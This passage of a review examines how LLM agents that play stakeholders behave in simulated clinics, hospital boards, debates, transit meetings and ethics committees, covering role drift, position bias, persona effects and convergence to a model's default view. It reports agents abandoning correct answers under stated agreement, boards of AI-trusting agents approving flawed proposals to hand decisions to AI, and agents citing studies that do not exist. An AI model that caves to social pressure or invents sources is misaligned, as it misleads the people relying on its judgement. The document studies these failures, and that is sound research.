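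The minutes alone would be a poor record to compare a simulation against. Federal Reserve members often prefer different rates, by 13 to 100 basis points in the 1970s meetings that Kazinnik and Sinclair cite, but few vote against the chair's proposal. If hospital boards behave similarly, a realistic simulation of the St. Francis meeting would include people who still disagree but vote with the majority. A simulation in which everyone was convinced would produce the same minutes, but it would overstate support for the plan once the nurses had to carry it out.

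Readers cannot detect this kind of error by rating how natural the transcript seems or how good its arguments are, because they do not know what the real nursing director wanted before the meeting or still thought after it. Jang and colleagues also found that discussions can receive high quality scores even when no agent changes its position.

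## An audit of agents given clinical and operations roles

Some users of stakeholder agents need only numbers from them. Software that schedules a clinic's appointments, for example, needs weights for how much patients' waiting matters compared with a doctor's overtime. Collecting these weights from patients, doctors and managers is slow, and few people can easily put a figure on them. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents playing these parties could supply the weights instead.

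The audit had no human weights to compare with the agents' answers, so it tested internal reliability: whether the weights changed sensibly with conditions in the clinic, differed between roles, and stayed stable when the procedure changed in ways that should not matter. Agents that fail these checks have no stable preferences to compare with those of real patients and doctors, and agents that pass could still misrepresent those people.

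### Scoring a clinic's priorities

In the first part of the study, three agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on local hardware. The intake agent represented patients and timely access, the provider agent represented doctors and a sustainable workload, and the scheduler agent represented operations and efficient use of the clinic's capacity. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent scored the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's overtime and the provider's idle time between patients.

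Before scoring, the agents read one of ten invented descriptions of a clinic session, with facts such as the current time, the number of patients left and the average wait. Boresta and colleagues also made two altered versions of each description. One added 25 to 40 minutes to the average wait, and the other moved the clock up to two hours later and added 35 to 55 minutes to the projected overtime. In a fourth condition, the agents saw no description. Each agent answered 20 times for every description and condition, giving 2,400 answers in total. Dividing an agent's average score for each criterion by the sum of its three averages gives weights that add up to 1.

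The agents then revised their scores over three rounds. In one procedure they saw only each other's scores. In another they also exchanged arguments, each writing a one-sentence reason and a one-sentence objection to another agent. The prompts for both procedures repeated the agent's role and included the instruction "Do not move merely to create consensus."

The third procedure, the mechanical averaging control, used a formula to move every score 35% of the way towards the group's mean in each round. If an agent gave waiting an 8 and the mean was 6, its score would fall to 7.3, then 6.85, then 6.55.

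### Role differences before and after discussion

Each role has a criterion that its description emphasises: waiting for the intake agent, overtime for the provider and idle time for the scheduler. The role-differentiation score is the weight an agent gives to its own criterion, minus the average weight that the other two agents give to it. If λ(e, c) is the weight that agent e gives to its own criterion c, and e′ and e″ are the other agents, then

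RD(e) = λ(e, c) − ½ × [λ(e′, c) + λ(e″, c)].

Suppose the intake agent rates waiting, idle time and overtime 8, 4 and 5, the provider rates them 5, 3 and 9, and the scheduler 5, 7 and 5. Each agent's ratings add up to 17, so the intake agent's weight on waiting is 8/17, or 0.47, and the other two agents' weight is 5/17, or 0.29. The intake agent's score is the difference, 0.18. A score of zero would mean its role made no difference to how much it valued waiting, and a negative score would mean it valued waiting less than the other agents did.

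Three agents in four conditions give twelve scores. A score counts as positive or reversed in the table only if its whole 95% interval lies on one side of zero. The intervals come from resampling the ten clinic descriptions.

| Procedure | Positive | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

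The persona prompts clearly worked at first, but most of their effect disappeared within three rounds. After exchanging scores, the provider agent gave overtime less weight than the other agents did in all four conditions, although its prompt still told it to limit work after hours. The three scores that stayed positive were all the scheduler's. Exchanging arguments produced fewer reversals, one of which is marginal because its interval ends just below zero.

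Mechanical averaging kept all twelve scores positive because the formula makes the agents' scores more alike without changing their order, but it shrank the differences to roughly a quarter of their original size. Where role differences survived an exchange of scores, they remained larger than after averaging. In the unaltered clinics, for instance, the scheduler's score was 0.078 before discussion, 0.058 after exchanging scores and 0.022 after averaging. The averaging control shows that agents can move towards agreement without reversing anyone's priorities, so the reversals came from something else in the language models' revisions.

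Boresta and colleagues also measured how far the agents' weights lay from the group average. In clinics running late, this spread rose from 0.022 to 0.045 after the agents exchanged scores and to 0.043 after they exchanged arguments. Part of the increase may be noise, because the starting weights average up to 20 answers and each later weight comes from one. The agents still disagreed, but their differences no longer matched their roles, so a user who checked only for continuing disagreement would miss the change.

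The study doesn't establish that hearing the other agents caused the loss. The revision rounds also used a different prompt and a lower temperature (0.2 instead of 0.7), and unlike Jang and colleagues, Boresta and colleagues did not run sealed monologues for comparison.

### Weaker responses to clinic conditions

Before discussion, all three agents responded sensibly to the altered descriptions, scoring waiting higher when waits were longer and overtime higher when the session was running late. Discussion weakened both responses, as these average changes on the 1–9 scale show.

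| Change in score | Before discussion | Exchanging scores | Exchanging arguments | Mechanical averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, when waits are longer | +0.59 | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.59 |
| Overtime, when the session runs late | +2.51 | +0.98 | +1.27 | +2.51 |

The intake agent, which spoke for patients, lost the most relevant response, its reaction to how long patients waited. Before any exchange, longer waits raised its score for waiting by 0.56 points. The change was −0.10 after an exchange of scores and +0.06 after an exchange of arguments, and neither of these differs clearly from zero.

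The transcripts would not have revealed this. In the second and third rounds, 95.6% of valid argumentative turns (1,118 of 1,170) cited an argument another agent had made in the previous round. The agents also had to list the clinic facts they had used, and they listed the average wait in only 9.4% of turns when it was unusually long, compared with 3.4% in the unaltered clinics. A coder would rate these discussions highly for reciprocity, even though the agents rarely listed the fact that should have changed their scores.

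### From weights to an appointment schedule

Boresta and colleagues then used the weights to schedule a session in which one provider sees seven patients. The visits take 291 of the 300 minutes available. Two of the possible schedules have these totals, in minutes:

| Schedule | Patients' waiting | Idle time | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 25 | 16 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 6 |

To make the criteria comparable, the method divides waiting by 120 and the other two totals by 60. It multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up, and the schedule with the lowest sum wins. After an exchange of arguments, the agents' average weights for waiting, idle time and overtime were 0.493, 0.184 and 0.323 in clinics with long waits. These give

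A: 0.493 × 23/120 + 0.184 × 25/60 + 0.323 × 16/60 = 0.0945 + 0.0767 + 0.0861 = 0.2573

B: 0.493 × 50/120 + 0.184 × 15/60 + 0.323 × 6/60 = 0.2054 + 0.0460 + 0.0323 = 0.2837

so the clinic should choose A. In clinics running late, the weights were 0.405, 0.178 and 0.418, which give

A: 0.405 × 23/120 + 0.178 × 25/60 + 0.418 × 16/60 = 0.0776 + 0.0742 + 0.1115 = 0.2633

B: 0.405 × 50/120 + 0.178 × 15/60 + 0.418 × 6/60 = 0.1688 + 0.0445 + 0.0418 = 0.2551

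and now B wins. Patients wait 27 minutes longer in total, and the provider has 10 minutes less of both idle time and overtime.

A one-point change on the nine-point scale can change which schedule is chosen. Moving from A to B adds 27/120, or 0.225, for waiting and saves 10/60, or 0.167, on each of the other two criteria. The weights add up to 1, so if λ is the weight on waiting, B wins when 0.225λ is less than 0.167 × (1 − λ), which is when λ is below about 0.426. With scores of 6, 2 and 6 for waiting, idle time and overtime, the weight on waiting is 0.429 and A wins. With scores of 6, 3 and 6, it is 0.400 and B wins.

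The result also depends on the divisors. If the method divided waiting by 60 instead of 120, the threshold would fall to 0.270 and both sets of weights would select A. The agents rated importance in general, without seeing the divisors or any candidate schedule. Treating their ratings as an exact exchange rate between minutes of waiting and minutes of overtime is an extra assumption.

A clinic that is running late can reasonably choose less overtime, so the change from A to B is not an error in itself. The change caused by discussion is more worrying. Before discussion, the average weights selected a schedule with 72 minutes of waiting and no overtime for clinics with long waits, and one with 86 minutes of waiting and no overtime for clinics running late. Both kinds of discussion changed the selected schedule in all four conditions, always to one with less waiting and more overtime, while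 mechanical averaging changed none of them. Without weights from real patients and doctors, nobody can say whether discussion made the schedule better or worse.

### Allowing for uncertain weights

Boresta and colleagues handle unreliable weights with robust optimisation, which chooses the schedule that does least badly over a range of plausible weights instead of the one that does best at the average weights. For each criterion, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the agents' weights.

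In clinics running late, after an exchange of arguments, these ranges were 0.316–0.554 for waiting, 0.071–0.267 for idle time and 0.310–0.500 for overtime. Schedule B has long waits, so its worst weights (0.554, 0.136 and 0.310) put as much as possible on waiting, giving a cost of 0.296. The worst weights for A (0.316, 0.267 and 0.417) give a cost of 0.283. The robust method therefore selects A. Its worst-case cost is about 4% lower than B's, though its cost at the average weights is about 3% higher.

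The robust and average-weight methods selected different schedules in ten of the 16 combinations of clinic condition and procedure. This is a useful warning that the decision depends on weights the agents do not supply consistently. The robust method protects only against variation among the agents' answers. If discussion leads all three agents to give waiting time more weight, the whole range of weights shifts with them, and the robust schedule reflects the same bias.

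### Choosing between emergency department configurations

The second part of the study inferred the agents' weights from their choices, so the agents never had to state them. Patient, physician and operations agents compared eleven emergency department configurations from an earlier simulation. The configurations differed in how long a minor injuries unit was open for patients with less urgent problems. Longer hours reduce waiting but use more staff time. For each configuration, the agents saw the average wait in minutes and the unit's weekly opening hours. No configuration beat another on both, so every choice involved a trade-off. The agents compared each pair in both orders, in separate requests.

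Boresta and colleagues then fitted a model of the probability that an agent picks the configuration with the shorter wait:

P = σ(θ_w × Δw − θ_c × Δc + γ × z), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Δw is the waiting time saved, in units of 15 minutes, and Δc is the extra opening hours, in units of 63 hours. θ_w and θ_c measure how strongly each difference affects the choice. In the last term, which captures the order effect, z is 1 when the configuration with the shorter wait comes first and −1 when it comes second. An agent that ignored order would have a γ of zero. The agent's weight on waiting is θ_w / (θ_w + θ_c).

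For example, suppose an agent chooses between a 90-minute wait with 60 opening hours and a 94-minute wait with 48. Here Δw is 4/15, or 0.27, and Δc is 12/63, or 0.19. Suppose also that θ_w is 3 and θ_c is 1, so the weight on waiting is 0.75. With no order effect, the agent would choose the shorter wait 65% of the time. If γ is 1.5, it does so 89% of the time when the shorter wait comes first and 29% when it comes second. Someone who tested only one order would draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent values.

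The agents ran on two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Boresta and colleagues fitted the choice model to 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31. They compared its predictions with those of a simpler model that used only which option came first. In the table, the gain is the reduction in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual choices.

| Model and role | Chose the first option | Same choice in both orders | Chose the option better on both counts | Gain over order alone | Passed the screen |
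|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B patient | 87% | 26% | 7 of 10 | 0.006 | No |
| 9B physician | 90% | 19% | 9 of 10 | 0.002 | No |
| 9B operations | 85% | 23% | 8 of 10 | 0.002 | No |
| 27B patient | 82% | 35% | 10 of 10 | 0.075 | Yes |
| 27B physician | 82% | 29% | 10 of 10 | 0.009 | No |
| 27B operations | 69% | 61% | 10 of 10 | 0.071 | Yes |

The smaller model's agents picked the first option in almost nine cases out of ten. An agent that always chose the same configuration, whatever the order, would have picked it exactly half the time. The full choice model predicted these agents' choices correctly exactly as often as the rule "always predict the first option".

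An agent that ignores the numbers and picks the first option with probability p each time will choose the same option in both orders with probability 2p(1 − p). This gives a baseline for order agreement. For the 27B physician agent, p is 0.823, so the baseline is 29%, which matches the observed figure. The three 9B agents are also close to their baselines. Only the 27B operations agent is far above its baseline, with 61% agreement compared with a predicted 42%.

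Simply repeating a comparison in the same order would not have revealed the problem. When Boresta and colleagues did this, the agents gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time. An agent that nearly always picks the first option will seem consistent if the order stays the same.

The fourth column comes from five extra pairs in which one option had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours. No set of priorities justifies choosing the other option, but the 9B agents chose it in six of 30 cases. In all six, the better option appeared second.

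To pass the screen, an agent had to choose correctly in all ten of these comparisons, make choices that were clearly more predictable from the two outcomes than from order alone, and have an estimated weight strictly between 0 and 1. The 9B agents failed the first two tests. The 27B physician agent failed only the second, because the 95% interval for its gain in predictability included zero (−0.030 to 0.048). Boresta and colleagues suggest that a physician's role may give less guidance on waits and opening hours than a patient's or a manager's, but they did not test this.

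Passing the screen is a modest achievement. The 27B patient agent passed even though it changed its choice in 65% of pairs when the order changed. The three 27B agents' estimated weights on waiting were 0.75 for the patient, 0.72 for the physician and 0.64 for operations, but the intervals overlap considerably, so these estimates don't show that the roles had different priorities. Boresta and colleagues also designed the screen after seeing the results, so it describes these agents more than it independently tests them.

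For the 9B patient and physician agents, the plausible weights spanned the full range from 0 to 1. The robust method then selected the same configuration for both, which it would also have selected without any input from the agents. For the 27B patient agent, using the robust method instead of the average weight cut the unit's opening hours from 74 to 56 a week and added about one minute to the average wait.

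Weights can also come from comparing the criteria themselves two at a time, as Gürcan and colleagues plan to do with real stakeholders. If waiting is three times as important as overtime, and overtime is twice as important as idle time, then waiting should be about six times as important as idle time. In *CritLens* (2026), only 57.3% of language models' sets of comparisons met the usual standard for this consistency.

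### Order effects in larger and reasoning models

The models in the study are small for 2026, and in the second part Boresta and colleagues turned off thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Better models might not have the same faults.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, give some reason for optimism. They moved the correct answer on a standard multiple-choice test to each of the four positions in turn. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 57 percentage points between positions. With no examples, Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied by 8 points, which fell to 3 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Models in thinking mode were almost unaffected by position. The improvement was less complete outside English, and GPT-5.2's accuracy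 on the Chinese version still varied by 21 points with step-by-step prompting.

Unlike those questions, however, a stakeholder's choice often has no right answer. In Boresta and colleagues' study, the 27B agents always chose the option that was better on both counts, whichever order the options came in, but strongly favoured the first option when they had to make a trade-off. A model that can work out a correct answer is less likely to rely on position, so a good result on factual questions is weak evidence that its preferences will be free of position bias.

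Reasoning before choosing doesn't reliably help small models with preferences either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted a similar choice model, with a term for position, to four language models with eight or nine billion parameters. When the prompt asked for an explanation first, the position effect grew in size in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it also reversed direction.

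Some much stronger models also show order effects. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, with each pair shown in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. In some cases, it chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. Its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw in 92% of those cases.

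Position bias is often small and sometimes favours the second option. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 69% to 82% for the 27B agents, and the other three preferred the second. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), humans choosing independently from a list showed a stronger position bias than the AI agents, so a hospital that swaps the order of options for its agents should do the same for its staff.

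Asking about each pair of options in both orders and averaging the answers removes a constant bias toward one position, but it cannot produce a preference the agent does not have. An agent that always picks the first option would score as exactly indifferent between every pair.

### Chairs, boards and specialists

Irrelevant details other than order can also change an agent's answer. A designer may add a temperament and outlook to a persona prompt just to make the agent lifelike, but these details can have very large effects, even in reasoning models.

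Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a surgical department with seven agents, most of them running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The department discussed 20 published cases of patients whose spinal cords were compressed by wear in the neck. Bai and colleagues generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word in every run. They changed only the persona prompts of the deputy and the chair, who made the final decision alone.

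The chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no persona, 93% with an autocratic persona, 52% with a consultative one and 2% with an avoidant one. The first version of each persona included rules of conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly, so part of the effect comes from following instructions. But a version that described only personality traits, without mentioning surgery or tests, still produced rates of 77.5% for the autocratic chair and 15% for the avoidant one. Surgery remained the eventual plan in at least 88% of decisions under every persona, so the persona mostly affected whether the chair chose to operate immediately or after more tests.

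The strong personas also made the department look more reliable. Three runs of the same case all agreed in 50% of cases without a persona, 85% with an autocratic chair and 90% with an avoidant one. A chair who ordered immediate surgery in 93.3% of runs regardless of the patient would order it in all three runs in about 81% of cases (0.933³). Nearly all the agreement under the autocratic chair therefore reflects its bias towards operating. Repeating a comparison in the same order can likewise make a consistent bias look like reliability.

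In one case, a 75-year-old man had signs of fluid build-up in the brain and a compressed spinal cord. The chair without a persona reached a different conclusion in each of three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The patient's real doctors also performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse and he later received a shunt to drain the fluid.

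These results seem to conflict with Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Federal Reserve, where changing the chair had almost no effect. The likely reason is that Federal Reserve members vote and can defeat the chair's proposal, whereas the surgical chair decides alone. Someone simulating St. Francis would need to know both what the chief executive is like and how much the chief executive can decide alone.

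Personas can matter just as much when every board member votes. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had boards of GPT-4o agents vote on short business proposals. Some proposals contained a fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as figures that did not add up. Boards whose members trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, compared with 51.4% for boards whose personas did not mention AI and 14.9% for boards sceptical of AI. All three types of board approved at least 97.5% of the sound proposals.

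The sceptical persona stressed verification and human oversight, which probably made its members more careful in general. They approved flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI only 3.5 percentage points less often than flawed proposals about ordinary operations. Describing a persona's attitude to technology could therefore also change how a simulated hospital board judges a budget.

Who a question names as the decision-maker can have a similar effect. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models favoured individual autonomy when the decision belonged to the patient, the patient's welfare when it belonged to clinicians, and fairness to everyone when it belonged to a committee. Real institutions may follow the same pattern, but a simulation with this pattern built in can't show whether a particular committee does.

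Giving a model a professional role sometimes has too little effect. Bai and colleagues cite a simulation of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists about cancer treatment, in which specialist role prompts changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) compared models' answers with those real specialists gave when colleagues questioned them in such meetings. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in reasoning mode, scored 3.43 out of 5 for clinical equivalence over 4,844 questions, and 11.8% of its claims had no support. This comparison tests a role more directly than Boresta and colleagues could, because it includes the real specialists' answers.

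It is also uncertain whether reasoning would stop agents from losing their roles in discussion. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), 17.1% of agents in reasoning mode kept their assigned belief throughout, compared with 34.6% in ordinary chat mode. That task had a correct answer, so abandoning a mistaken belief could be an improvement. But an agent playing a nursing director stops representing the director if it reasons its way out of a legitimate concern for staffing.

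Liu and colleagues include a vice-president of nursing in the St. Francis case, but their scores measure agreement between the parties, so they cannot show whether the nursing agent kept its own priorities. The role-differentiation formula could measure this if every agent stated its weights on the four issues before and after the meeting. A real nursing director would still have to complete the same exercise to check whether the agent's weights were right. Boresta and colleagues put this comparison with human stakeholders first among the remaining work.

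## Experiments on drift, agreement and who sits on the panel

The clinic agents in Boresta and colleagues' audit lost most of their role differences within three rounds, but the audit could not show whether hearing one another caused the loss. Controlled experiments can help identify the cause by changing one part of a simulation at a time, such as the persona, the exchange of arguments or the group's membership.

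### Drift towards the model's default position

A model's default position is the view it expresses when the prompt doesn't assign one. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents with assigned politics would move towards that position. A model wrote background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. A "default" agent was told only that it was an American. The agents took turns debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, they privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10. Each debate ran 40 times with different agents.

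The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. It leaned Democratic on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republicans made most of the concessions. The partisans drifted the same way without the default agent, even when two Republicans talked only to each other. Human discussion can instead increase polarisation, as it did among like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters in an English experiment by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), which Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

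Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the default position to test whether it was the cause. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had given while playing a Republican, then repeated the debates with the original persona prompts. All three agents' ratings on climate change fell, including the Democrat's. This is good evidence of causation because only the underlying model changed.

The models in that study are now obsolete, and newer models differ from one another. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 two-agent debates about the cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One agent had no assigned view, and its opponent had instructions to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral. Both agents rated their views from 0 to 6, where 6 was the strongest support for human causes.

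Luna had a clear default, starting at 5.91 when it had no assigned view. When Luna played the opponent, its average rating rose by about 1.2 points over 20 rounds, whichever model it faced. Gemini did not drift consistently. When it played the opponent, its average rose by 0.07 against another Gemini and fell by 0.79 against Luna. An extra instruction to manipulate the other agent had no consistent effect.

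Two Luna agents ended 1.26 points closer together on average, while mixed pairs moved further apart. The Luna agent with no assigned view barely moved in these debates, so the gap narrowed mainly because its opponent drifted towards the default view they shared. A panel that runs on a single model can therefore appear to reach agreement through argument when its members are drifting back to that model's default view.

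Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, simulated groups of ten agents with strong views on subsidies for electric cars. Five were in favour, such as a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and five were against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. After each of 20 rounds of discussion, the agents answered six questions, which gave a score from −1 to 1. The study added a control in which the agents answered the same questions without reading or writing any arguments.

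| Model | Still on assigned side after discussion | Average movement with discussion | Average movement without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Every agent stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion, so it was discussion that caused agents in the last three models to change sides. Newer models are not necessarily better at keeping a role, since GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the five. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a second issue, the four-day working week, although each result rests on only three to five runs.

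The strength of a persona's views also matters. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 agents less committed views, the spread of opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. A simulated nursing director who only "has concerns" about a plan may therefore drop them whatever the other agents argue.

### Convergence in simulated opinion networks

Researchers have also tested whether whole groups of agents reach consensus. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and opinions about a claim, from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour), with two agents at each value. At each of 100 steps, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a short post, and the other read it and gave its opinion, which a separate model converted to a number.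 All 15 topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy.

Each group began with an average opinion of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49, the measure of diversity. When the claim was false, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60. When it was true, the average rose only to 0.52, with a similar loss of diversity. Ten agents who all started convinced that global warming was a hoax ended at −1.3.

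Chuang and colleagues preserved disagreement by telling agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, which kept the standard deviation at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. But a designer who adds such an instruction has largely decided in advance that the group will stay divided.

The agents also tended to move towards the truth when they simply reported their opinions ten times without any contact, so social influence was not the only cause. A group can reach consensus by averaging its members' views or by moving to the model's default. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, separated the two by starting groups at different averages. In Yang's model,

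final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × default,

where κ is the share of the result that comes from the default. Suppose a group starts at 60 on a 100-point scale and the default is 10. Pure averaging (κ = 0) leaves the group at 60, an equal mixture (κ = 0.5) takes it to 35, and a completely dominant default (κ = 1) takes it to 10.

Groups running on four 2026 models ended within about 1.5 points of their starting average on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their starting average. The drop was 18 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The pull towards the truth that Chuang and colleagues found is therefore not universal and is strongest on settled facts.

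This is mildly encouraging for simulations of organisations, whose decisions seldom depend on settled facts, but averaging still isn't a safe assumption. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), which relied mainly on Gemini, found that biases from the model's initial training strongly shaped the consensus on a range of topics.

A designer also cannot predict how a larger group will behave from a test of two agents. In Yang's two-agent test, DeepSeek agents moved 0.43 points for every point the other agent's opinion changed, compared with 0.15 for Claude. When six agents argued in ordinary sentences, the order reversed. The Claude group ended with a spread of 3 points on the 100-point scale, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups ended with spreads of 59 to 76.

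Averaging alone cannot move a group outside its original range of opinion, so such a move is another sign of a default. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents discussed a medical diagnosis, and their confidence in the correct disease sometimes rose above the highest level any of them had started with. For Llama 3.1 70B, a formula that included a hidden belief pulling on each agent explained 44% of the variation in new runs, compared with about 5% for averaging. The formula had no clear advantage for Qwen3-32B and did much worse than averaging for gpt-oss-20b. If five hospital agents began with 40% to 60% confidence in a plan and ended at 80%, a designer would have reason to suspect a default, although a persuasive new argument could have the same effect.

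### Why agents give way

A common explanation for excessive agreement is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this by comparing models from four families before and after that training. Each model received factual questions alongside other models' arguments for a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, models gave way at least as often before the training as after it, so the training did not create the tendency and may have reduced it slightly. The test used small models without personas, and the result may not carry over to policy disputes.

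The later training may still reduce disagreement in another way. *SimBench* (2025) found that this training improved predictions of human answers on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided. Agents could therefore start out too similar to one another even if training does not make them more deferential.

There is stronger evidence that models defer to stated views. When Llama 3.1 8B read three unlabelled arguments for a wrong answer, it abandoned the correct one 36% of the time. When Kumarappan and Mujoo added a line stating that all three agreed, the rate rose to 81%. A single participant who argued for the correct answer cut the rate by 54 to 73 percentage points. If role-playing agents behave similarly, a nursing agent facing four colleagues who agree with each other would be far more likely to give way than one with an ally, and adding one agent to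 the panel could change the result.

This deference may have little to do with relationships between people. When Yang replaced another agent's opinion with an unattributed number, the effect was almost the same. A real finance chief might give much more weight to a view from the chief executive than to the same figure on a slide.

Personas may also fade during a conversation. The persona prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the transcript grows, so it may have less influence on later turns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite Li et al. (2024), in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. In Ko and Geiping's own 20-turn debates, pairs of agents running on the same model moved towards that model's characteristic style, whether they had opposing or neutral roles.

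Fading is probably not the whole explanation. The clinic agents lost their priorities even though the software repeated their roles in every revision prompt. In the electric-car study, by contrast, the committed agents stayed on their assigned sides through 20 rounds of questions when there was no discussion. However, this control removed the agents' own arguments as well as their colleagues', which left much less text in which a persona could fade. Sealed monologues would be a better test because they keep the agents' own arguments.

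### Changing who attends a transit meeting

Who attends a public meeting can affect its outcome. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, varied the attendance at simulated meetings on public transport planning. They created 64 personas with different incomes, ages, disabilities and ways of travelling, and drew panels of eight from them. One of the eight panel compositions was representative, and the others over-weighted particular groups, such as affluent older car owners or low-income people who depended on public transport.

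A planning agent proposed twelve routes, and software calculated their costs and coverage. Each panel member then critiqued the plan and gave it a vote between 0 and 1, and the planning agent revised the routes. This could continue for up to eight rounds. In some runs, a plan also had to pass fixed tests, including an average vote of at least 0.55 and no more than 20% of travel demand unserved. GPT-4.1-mini produced the critiques, votes and revisions, and each panel composition had ten runs in each condition.

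Average outcomes varied little with panel composition. On the smaller of two test networks, the median passenger cost across the eight compositions ranged from 16.7 to 17.2 when plans had to pass the tests, and from 17.1 to 17.9 when they did not have to. None of the differences in average outcomes was statistically significant on either network. Representative panels tended to produce smaller disparities between groups of passengers, but this could also have been due to chance.

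In a control without deliberation, a formula combined the panel members' preferences to pick a plan from a published catalogue, and it picked the same plan for all eight compositions. Cho and Wu conclude that attendance affects the outcome through deliberation. The evidence for this is weak. The catalogue for the smaller network had only 11 plans, so the panels' preferences could differ without changing the choice. The control also removed all revision of the routes along with the critiques. With deliberation, the differences between compositions were no larger than chance could explain, so much of the variation may have come from randomness in the generated text.

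Deliberation itself had a much larger effect. On the smaller network, it cut the operator's cost from 312 to between 129 and 142, but the share of demand served without a transfer fell from 99% to between 77% and 80%. A conventional algorithm that took equity into account beat every panel's median plan on passenger cost, operating cost and direct journeys.

Cho and Wu describe their aim as "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism", which is the right way to read the results. Real car owners and bus passengers might disagree much more than the ones GPT-4.1-mini simulated, so the small effect of panel composition does not show that attendance at a real hearing matters little.

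### Swapping two members of an ethics committee

Changing a panel can alter its reasoning even when the verdict stays the same. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a simulated committee that decided how to ration ventilators during the Covid pandemic. Each of six agents represented an ethical theory or a stakeholder. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four policies:

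- Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours and reassign them if necessary.
- Rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and health-service staff.
- Allocate once by prognosis and withdraw a ventilator only if treatment becomes futile.
- Follow the first policy, but give essential workers extra points.

Four agents sat on both panels. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the second included a legal adviser and a Kantian, who judged policies by moral duties. The lottery won 4–2 both times, but three of the four shared members changed their votes.

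| Permanent member | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and reassign | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reassign | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Allocate once |

The nurse changed its vote after the legal adviser argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another could break the law. The consequentialist also counted lawsuits and a loss of public trust among the harms. Adding the new members left the verdict unchanged, but a hospital that read the arguments would learn that support for reassigning ventilators might depend on a legal question it could put to a real lawyer.

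The transcripts are more useful for finding arguments like these than for measuring the effect of having a lawyer on the panel. ADEPT ran each panel only once, so some votes might have been different if the same six agents had met again. The agents also sometimes cited studies that do not exist. An invented study could change the result if another agent relied on it when voting, so a committee would need to check the agents' factual claims before using their arguments.

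### An executive with four advisers

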